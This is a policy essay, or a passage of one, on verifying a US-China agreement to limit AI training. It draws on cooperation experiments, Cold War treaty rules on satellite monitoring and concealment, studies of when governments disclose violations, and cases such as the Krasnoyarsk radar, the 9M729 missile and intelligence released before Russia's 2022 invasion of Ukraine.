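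Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can detect cheating by comparing two reports, as in Awaya and Krishna's model of a cartel. They made all signals public, which has the same effect as both players reporting their private signals truthfully. Each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one version, the two signals always matched if the players had made the same choice and were independent if they hadn't, so a mismatch proved that one player had cheated. When only one player cheated, the signals differed 68 per cent of the time. In the control version, the signals were always independent.

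More than half of the players given correlated signals understood that a mismatch proved cheating, and they used this information. Most of them played a version of grim trigger that punished forever after a mismatch. In theory, this threat could support full cooperation, while the ordinary grim trigger threat narrowly failed to do so in the control version. But the correlated signals didn't raise cooperation. Players who had proof of cheating usually never forgave it, and players in the control version were lenient enough to do about as well without proof.

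If an AI agreement lets the two sides compare declarations with measurements, it should therefore also set out how a state caught violating it can return to compliance. The experiment had usable data from only 136 participants and didn't test whether people would report honestly, so it doesn't show that comparing secret reports would work between governments.

### Paying to report

In *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kamei and Nesterov (2020) had 360 students at the University of York play in groups of eight, meeting a randomly chosen member of their group each round. In most versions, players could report what their partner had done after a round. The report went either to the partner's next opponent or into a record that all the partner's later opponents could see. Reporting was free in some versions and cost one point in others,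 a much simpler loss than that of an intelligence source.

When reporting was free, most people reported and cooperation was high, whether or not there was a lasting record. The one-point fee discouraged most reports. With the fee, the option to report had almost no effect on cooperation if reports reached only the next opponent. With a lasting record, people still paid to report only occasionally, but the reports accumulated and cooperation improved.

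The one-point fee was small. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points and mutual cheating 10, so one point is about 0.07 on the scale of the running game. The earlier example of a lost intelligence source used a loss of 0.20. If people hesitate to give up 0.07, a government that risks losing an agent will probably stay silent more often. The lasting record suggests that preserving the few reports governments do make could partly solve this problem, because one disclosure can then be useful for years.

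Camera and Casari had already found that paid reporting failed to improve cooperation when it reached only the next opponent. Kamei and Nesterov added the free reports and the lasting record, and showed that the failure depended on both the fee and the lack of a lasting record. They also cite an experiment by John Duffy and colleagues in which people paid to learn about their own partner's past, and cooperation improved. Those people benefited directly from the information they bought, while a player who pays to warn others gets little in return. Governments similarly have strong reasons to collect intelligence and weaker reasons to share it.

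The experiment is more like allies warning one another than the United States confronting China. Its reports went to third parties who would meet the accused player later, and the software didn't allow false reports. Two governments that deal with each other repeatedly can at least punish a violation themselves. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Jack Ochs in which people sustained cooperation in fixed pairs but not when they changed partners within a group every round. A treaty among many states could therefore need a common record more than a bilateral deal would.

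### From students to governments

After each game, Aoyagi and colleagues showed both players the complete history of choices and signals, so players could learn how often their suspicions had been justified and use this with the next partner. In the first game, under all three kinds of monitoring, cooperation was 23 to 26 percentage points higher after a good signal than after a bad one. By the last game under private monitoring, the gap had grown to 54 points. A government, by contrast, might wait decades to learn whether an intercept was misleading, or might never learn.

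Washington and Beijing would also be like players in their first game, able to draw only on experience from other agreements, where the stakes and the evidence were different. In Dvorak and Fehrler's version with private signals and one chat, constant cheating accounted for an estimated 37 per cent of strategies in the first three games and 2 per cent in the last three. The two estimates use different methods, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But most of the encouraging results come from players who had already practised with several partners.

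Mistakes in the laboratory cost players little money. In most of Aoyagi and colleagues' sessions, a player who cooperated while the partner cheated lost about 23 cents compared with mutual cooperation. Each new game also started afresh with a different partner. A country deceived by a rival's secret training run might not get a fresh start, so its government would have more reason to punish early or refuse the deal. High stakes could also make both sides more careful, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

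The participants knew exactly how reliable their signals were and received one every round. They couldn't hide their choices or plant false signals. In an AI agreement, a government could split up a training run to hide it or feed misleading information to a known spy. It could then make repeated violations look like isolated errors, exploiting the leniency that helped people cooperate in the laboratory.

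Governments also have advantages that the participants lacked. They know who their rival is, can talk whenever they like, and can investigate a suspicious report before responding, for example by ordering another satellite pass.

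## What treaties say about spying from a distance

A satellite is of little use if the other side has blinded it or covered the site it is meant to observe. American and Soviet negotiators tried to rule out both in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Under Article XII, each side uses its own national technical means (NTM) to check compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Neither side may interfere with NTM that the other operates in that manner, or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. The ban on concealment does not require either side to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul.

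The two governments signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles (SALT I) the same day as the ABM Treaty. Its Article V, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, has the same wording. The American physicist Richard Garwin and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev say the ABM Treaty set the precedent of accepting national technical means (NTM) and banning interference with them. Later treaties adapted the wording, and at least one draft AI treaty copies it.

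| Treaty | Rule on concealment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | No deliberate concealment; current practices exempt | Both ended |
| SALT II, 1979 | Same, with added rules on missile tests, telemetry and silo covers | Never ratified |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No concealment, deliberate or not; some base practices exempt | Ended 2019 |
| START, 1991 | As INF, with a separate duty to share telemetry | Expired 2009 |
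| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | No general ban; states may shield unrelated sites | Not in force |
| New START, 2010 | As START, with much less telemetry shared | Expired February 2026 |

### Which spying the formula protects

According to *Technology and politics*, the United States had reason to leave NTM undefined because a list would have exposed sensitive systems and might have left unlisted ones unprotected. American negotiators usually attributed the Soviet position to US listening posts in third countries. Moscow would not recognise these posts, and Washington would not accept a definition that excluded them. Leaving the term vague let both sides sign, but it also let each decide for itself what it would tolerate.

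Satellite photography has the strongest claim to protection. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and at first objected to satellites on the same grounds. It quietly dropped the objection in 1963, probably because it wanted its own. But it kept a reservation, and a 1979 Soviet article on space law argued that observation from space became unlawful once it went beyond treaty monitoring into intelligence gathering.

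Photographs taken to guard against a surprise attack can also be used to choose targets. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the same study, discusses President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan of 1955, which would have let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. The flights might have calmed fears of a surprise attack, but they would also have given American bombers the target data they lacked, which is mainly why the Soviet Union refused.

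An AI agreement that borrowed the formula would probably protect a satellite photographing a data centre, but it would not protect an engineer who sold a laboratory's secrets, because a human agent isn't a technical means. Governments would also be unlikely to agree to tolerate break-ins to their cloud providers' networks.

The formula would therefore leave out the sources most likely to reveal a site's use, and Beijing could arrest the agent or repair the software flaw without breaking the agreement. When China signed the CTBT in 1996, it declared that it opposed the abuse of verification rights, including through espionage or human intelligence.

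### When hiding is deliberate

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), or SALT II, defines deliberate concealment measures as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification by national technical means (NTM). This definition is circular, so the examples attached to it are more useful. The treaty bans such concealment during missile tests, including attempts to hide which missile belongs to which launcher. It also bans shelters over missile silos if they impede verification.

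The negotiations help explain the exemption for current practices. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, which draws on declassified American files, describes an implied understanding from late 1970 that neither side would conceal things in ways that departed from its usual building practices. A shipyard that had always worked under a roof could therefore keep it, but a new cover over a silo would stand out as a change.

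Each treaty sends doubtful cases to a joint commission. Under the ABM Treaty, the commission considers unintended interference with national technical means (NTM), and SALT II adds unintended impeding of verification. This small addition is sensible because it lets a government complain about a tarpaulin that blocks its view without accusing anyone of cheating. The INF Treaty and START dropped the word "deliberate", so the accuser no longer had to prove intent. They also replaced the general exemption with narrower ones, such as for shelters that protect missiles from the weather.

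### Encrypted telemetry

Telemetry is much easier to hide than a silo. *Technology and politics* explains that a one-time encryption key makes the signal unreadable even to the most powerful computers. A state can also send the signal in a narrow beam to its own ground stations, or record the data on tape aboard the missile and recover it after the flight.

As a compromise, SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry except when doing so impeded verification of the treaty, but the text doesn't list the measurements that verification required. To settle a dispute, Washington would have had to name the measurements it was missing, and Moscow could then have worked out which ones American antennas had been picking up. The wording of the rule therefore created the same disclosure dilemma.

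In January 1984, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the understanding. He abandoned SALT II in 1986, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encrypted telemetry among the violations he cited.

START replaced the compromise with a much firmer rule. A state testing a missile had to broadcast all its telemetry and, with limited exceptions, could not encrypt it, jam it or beam it narrowly. It also had to give the other side tapes of the broadcast, with a summary of the missile type, flight date and recording speed. One published version of the telemetry protocol allows 50 days to hand these over, and another allows 65.

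In terms of the earlier models, START turned a private signal into a nearly public one. Both governments had the same recording, and each knew that the other had it. The receiving side revealed nothing about its antennas, because it got the tapes whether or not it could have intercepted the broadcast. Each side's analysis of the data remained secret. New START was weaker, since the two sides exchanged telemetry only by agreement and on no more than five launches a year.

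### Making weapons countable from above

Some rules required countries to change their weapons so that satellites could count them. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, but the same type also served as a heavy bomber. SALT II required the Soviet Union to give the tankers "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features, not just different paint, that showed they could not do a bomber's job.

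Treaties used counting rules for things that satellites couldn't see. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. SALT II also counted every long-range missile launcher around two Soviet towns, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, towards the limit on multiple-warhead launchers. These rules meant that analysts didn't have to establish what each silo held.

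At some bases, the Soviet Union used garages with sliding roofs to house mobile missiles that the INF Treaty permitted but that resembled banned ones. The treaty let the United States request a display at such a base up to six times a year. Within six hours, the Soviet side had to open the roofs and bring the missiles into the open for satellites to photograph.

An AI agreement could apply similar counting rules to data centres, although no treaty has tried this. It could count any site with enough chips and electricity for a covered training run as capable of one, whatever the site was computing. Satellites could help check such a rule. The rule would also cover many commercial sites that never train a large model, and their owners would object.

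### Satellites that officials could not discuss

For years the treaties protected satellites that American officials would not publicly acknowledge. The Kennedy administration imposed this silence in 1961, and it lasted until 1978, when President Carter confirmed that the United States photographed Soviet territory from space. *Technology and politics* suggests that the silence probably helped Soviet officials who favoured satellite reconnaissance win over colleagues who wanted to treat satellites like spy planes.

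In May 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed a more open arrangement, a satellite used only to verify a treaty, so that neither country would have to reveal its spy satellites. According to The Space Review, NASA noted that an open system would provide a basis for challenging violations found by secret sources. For example, if an agency found a hidden site through an intercept, its government could show the other side a photograph from the open satellite. The administration didn't adopt the plan.

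Secrecy also made it harder to draft limits on weapons. One way to ban tests of multiple-warhead missiles was to prohibit the release of several objects in space, but this could also have covered American spy satellites, which dropped their film to Earth in several capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, reported that his staff could find no observable difference precise enough to distinguish these capsules from warheads. An AI agreement could run into a similar problem, because intelligence agencies may need their own large computing clusters to analyse what they collect.

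The threat to punish violations also depends on what the other side thinks the satellites can see. A paper in the declassified files of the National Reconnaissance Office argues that verification depended partly on the Soviets believing that American systems could supply the information Washington wanted. The belief-free plan described earlier similarly requires each side to know how often the other's intelligence is wrong. A treaty that relies on NTM gives a rough indication of this. By agreeing to limit silos without inspectors, Washington showed Moscow that it thought it could count the silos from orbit.

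That confidence could be excessive. During the talks, one officer wanted the agency's representative to temper all parties' optimism about the agency's satellites.

### Better evidence, still secret

The ban on concealment matters a good deal in the running game. Under the belief-free plan, the agreement was worth 0.96 when both kinds of error had a rate of 10 per cent. If concealment makes each service miss 60 per cent of secret runs, the value falls only to 0.88, but the plan fails when the miss rate reaches about 61 per cent. A modest increase in concealment can therefore end cooperation that had seemed fairly secure.

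The formula does not make the evidence common knowledge. Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the parties provide information to the commission "on a voluntary basis", and SALT II repeats the phrase. A government that photographs a violation may therefore keep the picture to itself.

The CTBT gives states a reason to share intelligence. A member state may use information from its NTM to request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve the request. A state with secret evidence would probably have to show them some of it to win their votes.

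States without satellites had long objected to leaving verification to those that could afford it. *Technology and politics* reports that many of them preferred an international approach, and France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency in 1978. The CTBT partly meets the objection with a global network of sensors whose data all members can use. Sharing data this way under an AI agreement would also help countries that host chips but have no reconnaissance satellites.

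The promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites is harder to keep when the same satellites have military uses, because a satellite that both checks a treaty and guides weapons is an obvious target in a crisis. *Hunting the Red Bear* (Elliott School of International Affairs, 2024) reports the historian Aaron Bateman's finding that American reconnaissance satellites were part of a Pentagon effort to gain a technological edge over the Soviet Union, which helped drive an arms competition in space.

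### What remains in 2026

New START relied on much more than satellites. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* describes up to 18 on-site inspections a year by each side and a massive exchange of data. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia then relied largely on their own intelligence.

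That left some doubt about compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. Analysts can count missiles in satellite images but not the warheads inside them, so a small excess is very hard to confirm without inspectors.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would respect the limits for as long as Washington did. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no arms control agreement, according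 to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*.

New START's protection for national technical means (NTM) lapsed with the treaty. Attacking another country's satellite would still be an act of aggression, but a state can obstruct verification in many milder ways. China was never a party to the American treaties with Moscow that contain this protection, so Washington and Beijing would have to write their own version. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* argues for a global treaty against interference, which could cover both countries before they reach an agreement on AI.

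### Concealment and computing

None of these treaties covers computing, so how they would apply to data centres can only be inferred. Under the 1972 wording, the exemption for current practices would probably remove most of the ban's effect. Data centres have roofs, some have their own power plants, and their operators routinely encrypt traffic to protect customers. These all serve ordinary commercial purposes, but each hides something an analyst would want to see. Opening the roof wouldn't help much, because a satellite would see racks and cables but not the program running on them.

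The exemption could also reward a state for hiding early. If China moved its clusters underground during negotiations, underground construction would already be a current practice when the treaty was signed. Negotiators could choose an earlier baseline date, or follow the INF Treaty and list the kinds of cover they would allow.

Splitting a run across several sites is harder to classify. A company might do it because no single site has enough electricity, but it would look the same as evasion in satellite images. Under a ban on deliberate concealment, the accuser would need evidence of motive, which would probably come from an agent or an intercept that it didn't want to expose. The agreement could instead count the combined computation of all sites working on one model. The accuser would then not have to prove motive, but would still have to show that the sites were working together.

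START is a better guide than SALT II on encryption. A rule against encryption that "impedes verification" would revive the argument over SALT II, and a general ban would expose every customer's data. START required each side to hand over one narrow stream of information. For a large cluster, the equivalent might be the declaration of power use discussed earlier, which could reveal weeks of heavy computation, but not its purpose, without disclosing the model or the customers' files.

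## Archives and statistics: publicise, raise privately or tolerate

None of the treaties just described obliges a government that finds a violation to act on it. The government can publicise what it knows, raise the matter privately with the accused state, or silently tolerate the violation, as governments do with much ordinary spying.

In the earlier models, the choice matters because it changes what each side knows about the other. If an American envoy tells Beijing that Washington has found an undeclared training run, the accusation becomes common knowledge between the two governments, even if the envoy shows no evidence. Beijing may deny the charge, but an American response will not surprise it. A public charge also reaches allies, legislatures and other rivals, who may help or react badly. If Washington stays silent, Beijing cannot tell whether the Americans are being patient or have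 noticed nothing.

| Choice | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publicise | Other states and voters add pressure | Exposes sources; the accused may dig in; others may copy the violation |
| Raise privately | The accused can back down without embarrassment | Warns the accused; takes time; outsiders cannot help |
| Tolerate | Protects sources; others have nothing to react to | The violation continues, and nothing deters the next one |

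A government can publicise a secret at any time, but once it has made a public charge, it cannot withdraw it without embarrassment.

### Nuclear programmes that Washington kept quiet about

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, describe two ways in which exposing violations can weaken international rules, though many scholars assume that it strengthens them. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns how many others break a rule may expect less disgrace for breaking it too. Under the threat mechanism, a state that learns of a rival's weapons programme decides that it needs weapons of its own.

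Their model has a violator, an enforcer and a bystander. The enforcer sees what the violator has done, but the bystander sees only what the enforcer reveals, and then decides whether to break the rules as well. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and is slightly worse off if it hides a violation. It therefore hides a violation only if the violator won't back down and the bystander would comply if it didn't know. In the appendix, Carnegie and Carson show that hiding fails if everyone knows how much the violator stands to gain, because the bystander can then work out what the violator has done.

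In the model, only fear of the violator can push the bystander into breaking the rules, because a state's willingness to comply doesn't depend on how many others comply. This leaves out the pessimism mechanism, so the evidence for it has to come from the archives.

Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents to study 13 secret nuclear programmes active after 1967, counting Iraq before and after 1990 as two. For each one, they judged whether American officials expected the country to give way under pressure and whether those officials expected other countries to seek nuclear weapons in response.

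| | Officials expected it to give way | Officials did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would follow** | Algeria, Libya: publicised | Argentina, Brazil: publicised |
| **High risk that others would follow** | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan: publicised | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa: hidden |

The United States hid all five of the programmes that the theory predicted it would hide, and none of the other eight. Picking five of the 13 at random would match the prediction one time in 1,287. That figure overstates the evidence, because Carnegie and Carson coded both the officials' expectations and the outcomes, often from the same documents. They also left out Iran because the case was still open, and Yugoslavia because key documents were still classified.

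Israel is the clearest case of tolerance. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make Israel give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection, and a State Department memo warned that a known Israeli capability would make other countries more likely to choose nuclear weapons and less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. That warning is some evidence for the pessimism mechanism. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". When Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, visited Washington that September, the two governments agreed to keep the arsenal secret. The New York Times reported the arsenal's existence the next year, but officials had expected leaks and hoped that enough doubt would remain to keep other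 countries from reacting.

South Korea's programme ended quickly. The United States identified it in 1975 and had considerable leverage as the country's military protector and biggest trading partner. American officials spoke quietly to potential suppliers of nuclear equipment, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976.

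Carnegie and Carson count South Korea as a case of publicity because their definition includes private contacts with other governments. Their study therefore compares telling others with telling nobody, and doesn't show whether approaching the accused government privately works better than accusing it publicly. Washington could also hide a programme from others while privately pressing the government running it, as it had pressed Israel.

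A simpler explanation is that Washington protected its friends. Carnegie and Carson concede that this has some force for Pakistan, but reply that neither Iraq nor India was an American ally. They also recognise that hiding violations can damage the rules in the long run, because states that know the enforcer sometimes keeps quiet may suspect violations that never happened. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to make an exception whenever a violation looks irreversible.

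### Telling inspectors but not the public

A government may also keep quiet to protect its sources. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines a way round this, in which an international organisation receives the intelligence in confidence, checks it and announces only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence given to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Governments shared more after the agency became better at protecting secrets, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

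We can be more confident in the direction of these results than in their size. Carnegie and Carson's 2020 book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, follows 14 countries, but only six of those histories continue past 1991, roughly when the agency began using more intelligence from member states. The Cold War had just ended, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to stronger inspection powers. Either change could have encouraged sharing or discouraged new facilities. Carnegie's replication data include declassified CIA documents and IAEA files, and such records will miss a disclosure that both sides have kept secret. Fewer suspected facilities could also mean that states had become better at hiding them.

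Carnegie and Carson argue in the book that the same dilemma arises in war crimes trials, trade disputes and foreign investment. For example, Germany's release of drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia alerted Serbian leaders, who had the graves destroyed. The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia later developed procedures to protect intelligence, and the United States gave it evidence that helped it indict Slobodan Milošević. Almost half of the 106 international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's sample had some process for handling confidential information.

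A government could instead make a public accusation without the sensitive details, but others would then have less reason to believe it. Carnegie notes in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* that revealing a cyber capability can quickly make it unusable. If Washington got its evidence from inside a Chinese cloud provider's network, a detailed accusation would probably end that access.

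Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while inspectors can visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation because other states regard them as legitimate. Arms control agreements generally permit agencies to pass their leads to inspectors. Acton thinks this sharing became more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran, and that effective verification depends on it despite the risks to both agencies and inspectors.

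Israel's theft of half a ton of Iranian nuclear files in 2018 produced leads of this kind. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, reports that the files identified facilities and activities previously unknown to the IAEA (FDD 2019). Israel also publicly named a warehouse in Tehran, where inspectors took samples in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, giving the agency its own evidence about that site.

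### Whose secrets the inspectors see

An inspectorate that depends on a few states' intelligence can end up serving those states' interests. Carnegie and Carson accept that a government can decide who comes under scrutiny by choosing what to share. Even if everything it shared were true, it could bias inspections by reporting on its enemies but not its friends.

LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a call for the IAEA's board to set rules for handling intelligence, because states could otherwise misuse it and undermine the agency's independence. It compares this with a 2014 speech by Russia's governor on the board, Grigory Berdennikov, who accepted that the agency may use information from third parties. Outsiders also find such material hard to judge. In 2012 the Associated Press published an Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield, and an article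 from the Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that the document proved nothing new because too little was known about it.

Inspectors can sometimes resist false intelligence from a government. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had given them to the agency the month before. The agency could expose the forgery because it had the documents themselves, while a summary would have given it little to check. The United States still invaded Iraq two weeks later.

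An inspectorate run by the United States and China would be hard for either government to capture, because both would supply it with intelligence about the other, but it would have no neutral members to settle a dispute. Each government would also have to entrust its secrets to a body partly staffed by its rival. The Washington Institute observes that governments are naturally averse to working with rival countries on nuclear secrets, and they would probably feel the same about AI.

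### Krasnoyarsk: six years to an admission

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could also help direct a missile defence. In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

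That autumn the United States raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, which met in private. The commission had helped to settle several disputes in the 1970s. For example, the Soviet Union soon stopped using an air-defence radar during missile tests after American delegates complained. This time the Soviet delegates answered that the new radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

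President Reagan said publicly in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, in the same report that accused the Soviet Union of encrypting telemetry. A year later he dropped the qualification. The disclosure risked little because Washington no longer kept its photographic satellites secret and Moscow could not move the building or change the direction it faced.

Even so, the dispute continued. In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building the radar if the United States gave up modernising two of its own in Greenland and England, but Washington refused. Soviet officials let three members of Congress inspect the unfinished site in September 1987 and suspended construction the next month. In 1988 the Reagan administration said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in September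 1989 to dismantle it, and in October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty.

It is hard to say which of these moves worked, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted new agreements. Both the private talks and the public charge failed for years. Shevardnadze also said that the new leadership had needed four years to learn the whole truth about the radar. If that is true, American diplomats spent part of the dispute arguing with people who didn't know what their own military had done. Soviet participants later said the site was chosen because building in the far north would have cost much more.

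### 9M729: a charge without details

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had tested one of these, the 9M729. Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, so American analysts had to establish that both used the same missile.

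American diplomats raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013, briefed NATO allies in January 2014 and made the charge public that July. In the public report, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile but did not name the missile or give the dates and locations of the tests. Russian officials replied that they didn't know which missile Washington meant. According to the State Department's 2017 compliance report, the United States had privately given them more detail, including the coordinates of tests and the names of companies that made the missile.

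A White House official finally named the missile in public in November 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly as far as the United States claimed. The treaty's joint commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute.

The allies also took years to accuse Russia outright. In December 2017 NATO said only that a Russian missile raised serious concerns. In July 2018 its members said a violation was the most plausible explanation. That December, days after Coats had described the tests, they declared that Russia had broken the treaty. By then President Trump had announced that the United States would leave it. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister and launcher and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, but American officials replied that a display could not prove the range. The treaty ended on 2 August.

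Withholding the details made Russia's denials easier and probably delayed the allies' support. Washington disclosed much more, and much earlier, before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But more openness about the 9M729 might not have saved the treaty, because by Coats's account Russia had completed its test programme by 2015, when the allies were still far from a joint position.

The outcome also shows a limit of Carnegie and Carson's model, in which the enforcer mainly worries that a bystander will copy the violation. No NATO ally responded by building a banned missile, but the United States, the state most directly bound by the same limits, left the treaty.

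### Suspecting an undeclared training run

Both disputes lasted about six years, while a large training run takes weeks or months. If Washington waited for a commission that met twice a year, as the one on Krasnoyarsk usually did, the run could end before the commission met.

A delay also weakens deterrence. In the earlier scheme where delegates announced violations, a penalty of 0.50 was enough if it came one round later. If a round lasts three months, a penalty that comes a year after the violation has to be 0.68. One that comes after six years has to be about 5.6, more than half the value of the whole agreement.

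On the other hand, China could correct an undeclared run just by declaring it late, whereas the Soviet Union had to demolish an expensive building to correct the radar. A late declaration would not undo any lead gained from the run, but it would still give some of the warning that the reference agreement is meant to provide. This is a reason to ask China about a suspected run early and privately.

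Washington could often ask Beijing about a site without exposing its best source. As with the open satellite NASA proposed, officials could cite a photograph of the site without mentioning the agent who identified it. Asking would still alert Beijing, which might move the remaining work elsewhere, so Washington would want to collect the evidence it needed first.

The case for hiding a violation is weaker here than it was with Israel. Washington kept Israel's nuclear programme quiet so that other countries wouldn't react, but a secret Chinese training run would most threaten the United States, which would already know about it. Officials might still want to keep the news from third countries, or from members of Congress who opposed the agreement, but they would be gambling that it never leaked. If they overlooked a small breach, they should still tell Beijing that they had seen it. Otherwise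 Beijing could reasonably conclude that American intelligence had missed it and that a second run would also go undetected.

An AI agreement could therefore let either side send a question at any time through a permanent private channel. An answer would be due within days, and after a fixed period the questioner could go public. A month might be reasonable for that period, since it should be shorter than the runs the agreement is meant to catch. Chinese officials would need some of that time to find out what a company or a military unit was doing, as Shevardnadze's account suggests. Washington would need it too, because its own report could be wrong. In the running game, if China cheated in one round out of 20, about two-thirds of Washington's bad reports would be false alarms.

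## Case report: declassified intelligence before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, but took more than three years to name the missile in public. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, American and British officials released intelligence about its plans within weeks of collecting it, and sometimes within a day. The case shows what the two governments gained by publishing secrets about a rival that could still change course, although it did not involve an arms control treaty.

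### From October to February

Russian troops began massing near Ukraine in September 2021. In October President Biden's advisers told him that Russia would attack that winter, though they couldn't say when. They cited satellite images, intercepted messages and local sources, according to The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that officials thought Moscow expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours, and that from the start Biden wanted an unclassified version of the material.

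Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews, describes the private warnings that followed. The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, sent memos to Kyiv at the end of October. In early November Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to tell Vladimir Putin what consequences he would face if he invaded. Putin would only speak by phone from the Black Sea coast. He ignored the warning and complained about an American warship. When Burns returned, he told Biden he thought Putin would invade.

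In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the intelligence chiefs of the NATO countries, with support from the head of MI6. Most of them doubted her, and some feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Biden told his staff to share as much as they could with allies and suggested making some of it public.

According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, the first large release came on 3 December, when the Washington Post published an American intelligence briefing with commercial satellite images. American officials estimated that 70,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine and forecast that the number could reach 175,000, enough for an offensive in early 2022. *Operation Overshare* (2022), a critical account in Harper's, calls this the start of a series of authorised leaks.

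In January the claims became more specific. The United States said Russian intelligence was recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Britain named Yevhen Murayev, a little-known former member of parliament, as the man Moscow wanted for prime minister. American officials later described a Russian plan to fake a video that would justify an invasion. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, recalled in ABC13's *Preemptive, public US strikes winning intelligence war with Russia* that they also released intelligence about a plan to target civilians who opposed the invasion.

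The date was harder to predict. Officials thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. When Russia claimed to be pulling troops back, Britain's head of military intelligence said publicly that he had seen no evidence of it. Less than a week before the invasion, Biden said he was convinced that Putin would attack within days.

### What officials released and what they withheld

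Haines said that officials from the different agencies could object to any release before it went out. According to TIME, this grew into a more regular system in which White House staff send a request to Haines's office, which agrees on wording with the people who produced the intelligence. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes a parallel process in London. One British insider described highly classified material reaching his desk one day and being made public the next.

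The two governments published their conclusions but withheld most of the evidence. *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023) reports that even many European allies did not get raw intercepts. One European foreign minister remembered the Americans saying, "You have to take our word for it." When a State Department spokesman described the alleged video plot, the journalist Matthew Lee asked for the declassified information. The spokesman said he had just delivered it, and Lee replied that the spokesman had only made allegations. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* makes the same criticism, noting that officials sometimes showed satellite pictures of troops but never showed evidence for their claims about pretexts.

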